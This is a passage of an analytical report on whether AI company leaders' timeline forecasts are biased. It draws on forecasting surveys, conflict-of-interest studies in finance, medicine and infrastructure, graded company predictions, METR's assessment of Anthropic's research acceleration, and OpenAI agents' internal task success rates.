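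The best-known study of past AI predictions seemed to show that expertise made no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column identifying experts. They had apparently used a column for how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures for four groups. In this table,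 AGI researchers are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people most committed to AGI gave the earliest dates, which any of the three causes would produce. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages would fit samples of only 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions, in the order of the table. If so, the first column represents 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

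AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* used an edited version of the same data and compared whole distributions. Among the most optimistic members of each group, AGI researchers expected human-level AI about 5 years sooner than other AI researchers did. Among the least optimistic, the difference was about 60 years or more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the typical difference at roughly two decades and treats it as an upper limit on the selection bias. Part of the difference may reflect what AGI researchers know or excessive pessimism among the researchers who stayed in other fields.

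AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compared the shapes of the distributions to try to identify the cause, but found that three explanations fitted roughly equally well. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their work will take, all their waiting times should be shorter by about the same fraction. If the cause is selection, their predictions should look like the early part of everyone else's. Real expertise might produce a narrower band.

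None of these figures isolates the effect of money on forecasts, because the groups also differ in what people work on. An academic who has spent ten years on AGI may be as committed to it as a company founder.

### Large surveys and the expert panel

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the median answer from each round of the survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

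| Year of survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) examines whether the recent shift is a response to evidence or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The forecasts from the last two rounds fall in or near that range. However, researchers with that habit would have answered about 2036 in 2016, when the median was 2061. The time remaining until the forecast date has since shrunk by many more years than have passed, so most of the shift looks like a response to progress.

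The wording of the question matters even more than the year. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than under the other wording. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Groups can also differ widely without any obvious financial cause. In the 2016 round, respondents from Asia expected such machines in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Anyone who compares company leaders with academics who answered a different question could therefore easily mistake an effect of wording or background for an effect of interests.

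The survey can't provide a clean comparison. Only 10% of the invited researchers responded in 2024, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at these conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers for bias in who took part, but such checks can't show what people who were never invited think.

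The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most relevant results, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a later wave, from June and July, which asked about AI's benefits and did not update the date.

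Anthropic's forecast was more than two decades earlier. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Some of the difference comes from the definitions. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times their cost. A system could match Nobel laureates in biology and physics years before it met that definition.

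LEAP also asks when most of its panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2040. The institute had earlier misinterpreted answers to similar questions. After it published *Introducing LEAP*, titotal, the physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* model, explained that it had treated forecasts of how panelists would vote as probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute revised its report. So Anthropic's forecast does differ from the panel's, but nobody can say how much of the difference is due to bias, or on which side.

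### Analysts, drug trials and railways

Other fields have measured the effect of interests far better, because their forecasts and claims come due in large numbers.

Stock analysts often work for banks that do business with the companies they rate. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied firms that went public in 1990 and 1991. Soon after an offering, analysts at the bank that had sold the shares issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. Over the following year, the shares they recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since most of the banks did better when they recommended companies that were not their clients. It is harder to rule out that companies hired the banks that already thought most highly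 of them.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts whose employers had underwriting ties to a company gave it more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts. Their earnings forecasts were generally no higher than other analysts'. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year or so, and a bad one embarrasses the analyst. If AI companies respond to the same pressure, their forecasts for next year should be much less biased than their forecasts for the next decade. The comparison is imperfect because analysts rate somebody else's company, while a chief executive is forecasting their own.

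*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 earlier papers to examine whether medical studies favour the manufacturers that sponsor them. The review, produced for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60% of independent trials favoured a drug, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The usual checks of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a well-run trial against a weak competitor or at a dose that favours its own drug, and can leave a disappointing result unpublished.

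This also applies well to the choice of a metric, since a firm can mislead through that choice even when its arithmetic is correct. The 27% figure does not apply to forecasts, because trials measure something that has already happened. The figure may also partly reflect selection, because manufacturers probably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that work.

An AI company's timeline most closely resembles a promoter's forecast for a railway or a bridge. The promoter needs money now, knows the project better than anyone else, and will face the result only years later. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecasts with outcomes in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) and *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005).

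| Forecast | Projects in the study | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, all types | 258 | 28% above the forecast |
| Cost, rail | 58 of the 258 | 45% above the forecast |
| Passengers, rail | 27 of 210 | 51% below the forecast |
| Traffic, roads | 183 of 210 | 9.5% above the forecast |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that nine out of ten transport projects cost more than forecast, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that promoters lied, because honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as people learn. Interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs gave this conclusion some direct support. Forecasters told him they had revised their figures repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. There is no similar private evidence about AI forecasts.

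Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that selection can produce much the same pattern. If every forecast is honest but noisy, a government that builds the projects that look cheapest will mostly build ones whose costs were underestimated. Investors in AI may choose companies similarly, by backing the founders with the most exciting expectations. One large difference between the fields is that railway passenger numbers nearly always fell short of the promoters' forecasts, while AI has repeatedly beaten the forecasts of people with nothing to promote.

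### Does disclosure help?

If interests bias a forecast, one remedy is to disclose them and let readers adjust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy. Some participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who had a closer look, suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

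| What the adviser earned more for | Adviser's average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest gave worse advice. They raised their suggestions by $4, perhaps because they felt less obliged to be fair to a listener who had been warned, or expected the listener to discount what they said. Listeners discounted the advice by only about $2.67 more than they did without the warning, so their guesses ended up higher. The experiment used small sums and strangers who would not meet again, while an AI executive has a reputation to consider. Still, it suggests that people who learn of a conflict have little idea how far to correct for it.

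Readers can also correct for a conflict of interest without considering the quality of the evidence. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Industry funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug, compared with public funding. The doctors penalised rigorous industry trials as much as careless ones. Someone who dismisses every company timeline similarly ignores the difference between a published data series and a remark on a podcast.

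Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could turn down a conflicting incentive, those who had to disclose it were more likely to do so. An independent evaluator could likewise refuse a company's money, but a founder with hundreds of millions of shares can't realistically avoid the conflict.

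### Company forecasts that have come due

The table judges eight dated forecasts by their original wording. All but one come from the heads of AI companies.

| Forecast | Original wording | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Miss |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Miss |
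| Translated, November 2024 | "Language singularity" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Miss; the firm never announced it |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Mostly a miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months, perhaps "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Miss |
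| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's definition |

Musk's second forecast was wrong. At the end of 2025, the best model that METR had measured had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about five hours, and capable engineers regularly complete much longer ones. Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge, because "may" allows for almost any outcome. Programmers were using agents heavily by the end of 2025, but AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

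Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months became the standard example of hype. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that the six months ended without AI reaching 90%. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had done so inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but his original wording had no such limit. A year later, The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) still gave Anthropic's figure as more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. That could conceivably mean 90%, and the share of code AI writes may differ from the share engineers accept. Even so, 80% at one company within 19 months was far closer to the forecast than most people would have guessed in March 2025.

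Altman's forecast of novel insights is the one that has most clearly come true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Korea Times reports that the models took 88 hours.

OpenAI announced the research intern in September 2026, on time. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) gives the company's definition: a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had not defined "intern-level" in that October livestream, so OpenAI effectively set the standard and judged whether it had met it. In OpenAI's own data for the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour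 tasks had required at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that the agents rarely did high-level planning. Human interns also need help and rarely plan a research programme, so OpenAI's claim to have met its goal seems fair.

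Two hits in eight forecasts is a poor record, but the forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember bold claims and keep repeating the ones that fail. The misses mostly contain a percentage or a superlative, while both hits use terms that leave room for judgement. Companies may therefore look more accurate because some of their forecasts are vaguer.

Whether company leaders' forecasts look too optimistic also depends on how much lateness counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracking site, had settled five well-known forecasts from company leaders and others by September. It counted only one hit, a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd concludes that company leaders have been too optimistic "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The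 site counts a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, while Todd would consider it nearly right. Todd has himself argued for early AGI and has a record to defend.

### Outsiders were often too slow

People with less to gain from AI have also made many errors, mostly in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about the coming year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the LEAP wave of late 2025. The next table combines their results with those of the later LEAP wave and the 2024 survey of researchers.

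| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same | SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| The same | Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| The same | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
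| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI solves a mathematical problem such as the Clay Institute's | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's report noted, the hard set had 15 problems, so 33% is five problems. But small test size can't explain all the other results. On the mathematical question, the median researcher was wrong by almost 28 years, a larger error than any in the company forecasts above.

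The pattern began well before 2025. The journalist Kelsey Piper co-wrote a forum post showing that language models surprised both researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions about AI and other risks from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so neither knowledge of AI nor a good record in other subjects gave forecasters much of an advantage.

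One exception is Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which judged the forecasts for 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers "just right" overall. Outsiders also don't always underestimate the pace of change in matters other than test scores. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. A person can therefore underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that its effects on the world will take decades.

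Todd gives a technical reason why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often assumed a pace about halfway between the old one and the new one. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

The survey also offers a small test of whether people who expect early AGI are worse forecasters. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks, but Epoch AI found that they were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Early believers without a company to promote were evidently not much worse at forecasting a single year. If company leaders turn out to be worse, the selection of early believers into those jobs would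 be a poor explanation on its own.

### How large is the bias?

The evidence supports a bias towards early dates in company leaders' statements about future abilities, though the bias looks modest for forecasts of about a year. Under Todd's rule, the true wait is one to three times the stated one. Amodei's first forecast would fall slightly outside that range if Anthropic had still not reached 90% after 19 months. Part of this delay would probably remain without any financial interest, since the students' theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted.

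The size of the bias in longer forecasts is unknown. Musk's five-year forecast is now more than six years old and still unfulfilled. The study of analysts gives a reason to expect more bias in distant forecasts, and the two-decade gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is a rough upper limit on one part of that bias. But no study has followed the same people before and after they acquired a stake in AI, so nobody knows how much of the gap is caused by money.

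Companies can also understate progress, rather than overstate it, when they describe the present. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up.

This uncertainty makes a large difference to Altman's other forecast from October 2025. He thought it plausible that OpenAI would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, 29 months later. If the true wait is up to three times as long, the date falls between March 2028 and January 2033. The wait would have to be about ten times as long as Altman's to reach 2050, the LEAP experts' median for AGI, which is a harder milestone. None of the settled forecasts covered more than five years, so they neither support nor rule out a correction that large.

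## What do companies' private data add?

A biased forecaster inside a company may still know things that outsiders don't. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic had already trained three unreleased models. METR knew them as Models 2, 3 and 4, and their training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anyone who judged the pace of progress from public models that autumn was using old information.

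AI companies are also the first to see how much their models help with research, which matters more for recursive self-improvement than most benchmarks do. Outsiders saw some of this evidence in autumn 2026, when METR examined Anthropic from the inside and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents complete their researchers' tasks. Runaway progress seems close judging by METR's findings, but much further away judging by the task figures.

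### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could examine the test scores of unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers, counts of code, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data for METR and commenting on the analysis, so METR depended partly on the company it was assessing.

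The main measurement that METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae reports. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Nearly every version still gave about a doubling, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

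METR's overall judgement, which draws on more than the index, is that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It finds such an acceleration surprising because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Most of its staff on the project now accept the estimate, although they still disagree about parts of it.

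The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. The AECI also mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not sped up much even though models have begun to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades. Lewis's objection applies here too, since "1.9 times as fast" compares steps at different points on a scale whose units may not be equal.

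### What did Anthropic remove?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This concern is reasonable, because an account of exactly what sped up Anthropic's research would be valuable to every competitor. However, the same argument could justify removing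 evidence that the acceleration is fragile, and outsiders could not tell whether that had happened.

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | A chart of the scores, and tests of the released models | The scores of the unreleased models |
| Progress overall is about twice as fast | The index, and METR's list of reasons for doubt | Evidence that METR says strengthened its belief |
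| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Some remarks from interviews, and the timing | Most of the reasoning behind the number |
| Nothing is likely to stop the acceleration within 12 months | The conclusion only | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

A reader who trusts METR can accept the first two conclusions fairly easily. The last one matters most for a forecast of the singularity and has the least public evidence behind it. METR looked for limits on computing power, data and new algorithms, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next year. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result.

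METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Other experts, who can't see the documents, might have interpreted them differently.

Later assessments may be easier to check. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the eleven-week study. The companies still choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence.

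### Anthropic's own reports on the same question

Before METR's assessment, outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's risk reports, two of which had sections on automated research that METR reviewed. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of the February section. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

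The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could see in full. A report can therefore be unredacted and still be nearly impossible to check.

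In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but said it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR published its review of the August section on 5 November, the same day as the larger assessment. As Rodriguez points out, Anthropic had put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement, and the confidence interval is far too wide to distinguish it from 2. But someone who read "less than a factor of 2" might just as easily have imagined 1.2.

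### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, the simplest interpretation is that AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

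The timing supports METR's view. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, and it has lasted longer than METR would expect from a burst of hiring or a single discovery. Anthropic's figures also show that the share of research work Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because Anthropic's use of computing power grew no faster than before.

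The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's own numbers give a similar result. Its earlier models followed a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. At 1.9 times the old pace, models would gain about 26 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old pace. But the old trend may also include jumps from larger training runs, in which case removing only the latest one corrects too much. Buck Shlegeris pointed out in reply that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in.

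Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, since its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. OpenAI's figures leave more room for doubt. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster, although OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's estimate covers the whole industry at a time when progress was already fast, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

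Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This leaves open how much came from AI. METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out their explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Companies also had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026.

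The two explanations probably overlap. If a researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI agents in a day, an economist may count the money as an input, while METR would count the extra research as AI's contribution. A forecast depends on whether the effect can sustain itself. It can if better models make each dollar of research more productive, because each generation can then bring the next one sooner. If the company is mainly buying more inputs, the acceleration will fade when its spending stops growing so quickly.

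### From twelve times to twice

Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR judged these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

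Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, including how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. These details matter because "twelve times as productive" could mean that someone finishes the same work in a twelfth of the time, or that they now make many things they wouldn't have bothered to make before.

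Counts of code are more objective but just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This is his opinion, and others at METR disagree.

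A reader's reply to Kwa shows how much the gain from faster coding depends on the rest of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher originally spent half their time coding and half on other work, and every piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could only double their output, so they could use only twice as much code. If the amount of code rose eightfold, most of the new code would add nothing.

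A less strict assumption is that a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of the other work. Eight times the code then multiplies the researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. Suppose the company's progress depends in the same way on its researchers' output and on computing power for experiments. If only the researchers' output has increased, the pace of progress is multiplied by √2.8, or about 1.7. The exponents are invented, and others would give very different results. But a company could merge eight times as much code, have staff who feel twelve times as productive, and make progress less than twice as fast.

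### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published a more direct measure, the share of researchers' tasks that its agents complete. In September, it said it had used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In November, it extended the series to October. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

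The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring makes up a fifth of their work and coding the rest, their average success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half, the average rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which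 would hide some of the agents' improvement.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. This is weak evidence for a date, but it concerns the judgement that a self-improving system would need and that METR also found lacking in its November tests.

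### Naam's sixteen minutes

Naam used these figures to challenge the forecasts that rely on benchmarks. He calculated that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. He then estimated current models' 80% time horizons on METR's benchmark, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. His estimates were about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the internal figures.

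Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, an adjustment that favored the agents. METR's formula gives a rough check using only the two success rates for October, without adjustment. With each rate placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and 16 minutes is far below the range they cover, but Naam's figure clearly doesn't depend on an unusual choice of corrections.

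Much of the gap between 16 minutes and 9 hours may come from how the two measures count human time. METR timed capable people who were new to each problem, and Naam acknowledges that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own experts would take, a tenfold difference would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. The largest difference METR found on its own code, a factor of 18, would shrink it to less than 2. Vague instructions and the untidiness of real work could easily account for the rest. So Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 9 hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do 9 hours of a researcher's work, but the benchmark may be less exaggerated than his ratios suggest.

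He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This claim is harder to dismiss, because counting human time differently by a constant factor would not change the growth rate. The same rough calculation for March and October supports him, but the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
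|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents' 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, grew nearly as fast as on METR's tests, where it doubles every 3.6 months. Their 80% horizon hardly grew. On these figures, agents have become much more likely to complete long tasks some of the time, but not much more reliable on short ones. A change in the mix of tasks could produce the same pattern, since even a quick request may fail if it is badly worded or needs a tool that doesn't work.

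### Why unreliable agents can still speed up research

METR's estimate and Naam's can both be right because METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam calculated how long a task OpenAI's and Google's agents can reliably finish alone. AI can be very useful as an assistant even if it can't reliably finish tasks alone, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous research so far.

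Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand. Describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 10 minutes, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. If it fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is 10 minutes plus 54% of 180 minutes, or about 107 minutes, so the researcher works 1.7 times as fast with the agent, even though it fails more than half the time.

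The gain depends on how quickly researchers notice failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If each failure wastes an extra hour, the average time rises to about 140 minutes and the researcher is only 1.3 times as fast. Running several agents at once raises the possible gain but leaves more results to check. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four at once.

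### What the private data do to a date

A forecast depends heavily on whether it uses benchmark tasks or real ones. The next table extends three trends to a working month of 167 hours.

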